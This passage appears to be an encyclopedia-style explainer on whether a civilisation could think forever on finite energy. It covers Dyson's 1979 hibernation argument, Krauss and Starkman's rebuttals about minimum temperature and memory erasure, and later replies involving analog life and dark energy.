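Bennett and colleagues seem to be right about today's universe of hot stars and cold planets. Their model treats the sky as an unlimited heat sink, and they caution that the finite number of photons within reach might undermine both sides' conclusions about the distant future. They also note that the cooling sky gives a civilisation an extra reason to seize all the matter it can reach, including inert matter already at a uniform temperature. A universe full of civilisations waiting for it to cool would therefore probably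 look different from the one astronomers see.

### Thinking for ever on finite energy

In 1979 the physicist Freeman Dyson argued that a civilisation could have infinitely many thoughts using a finite amount of energy. Krauss and Starkman restate and then dispute his argument in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing*. Dyson assumed that a creature could be rebuilt to live at a lower temperature T, and that it would then have the same thoughts at a speed proportional to T. The energy needed for each thought also falls in proportion to T, so the creature's power use falls as T². At half the temperature, for example, it would think half as fast and use a quarter of the power.

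Getting rid of heat then becomes difficult. The most heat that a fixed amount of very cold matter can radiate falls as T³, faster than the heat the creature produces. Dyson's solution was hibernation. If the creature is awake for a fraction of the time proportional to T, its average heat output also falls as T³, and its radiators can work while it sleeps. Over all time,

number of thoughts ∝ ∫ T² dt

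energy used ∝ ∫ T³ dt

If the creature lowers its temperature as t^(−0.4), where t is time, its total number of thoughts grows as t^0.2 without limit. Its energy use falls fast enough that the total energy it uses stays finite. The thoughts come ever more slowly, and reaching twice as many takes 32 times as long. Dyson calculated that a society as complex as present-day humanity could continue forever on less energy than the Sun gives off in a day.

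Krauss and Starkman answered that the minimum temperature in an accelerating universe rules this out. Cooling a creature below that temperature requires a refrigerator that uses more energy than the cooling saves, so the energy needed for each thought stops falling and a finite supply runs out. They argued that the plan fails even without acceleration, because a hibernating creature needs an alarm clock, and every clock eventually breaks with nobody awake to repair it.

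Krauss and Starkman's more general argument is about memory. A civilisation can collect only a finite amount of matter, which in a fixed volume has a finite number of distinguishable states, so the civilisation must erase old information to think new thoughts. Each erasure releases heat and leaves the system with less energy. A finite system has a limited number of lower-energy states, so it can't keep erasing forever. A perfectly reversible machine could avoid erasing anything, but it would eventually repeat itself, and they don't count endless reshuffling of the same data as life.

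In *Is Life Analog or Digital?* (2001), Dyson accepted this for digital life, which stores information in separate states with fixed energy gaps between them. Once the thermal energy is far below the smallest gap, nothing in the machine can change. Dyson proposed instead a cloud of dust grains that held information in their positions and motions. The cloud could expand as it cooled, giving each grain more available states, so a finite number of grains would have a memory with no fixed limit.

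This answers the argument about memory but doesn't get around the minimum temperature. According to *The Beginning and the End* (2013), which cites Dyson's later writing, the scheme doesn't work if the universe's expansion keeps accelerating. *Dark Energy and Life's Ultimate Future* describes another possible solution, by John Barrow and Sigbjørn Hervik, who argued that if the universe expands slightly unevenly, gravity creates temperature differences that could power a computer for an arbitrarily long time. But dark energy, the unknown cause of the acceleration, makes that idea less promising too.

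The case against endless thought is therefore strong if dark energy stays constant and much less certain if it fades. Astronomers don't know what dark energy is, so they can't yet say which will happen.
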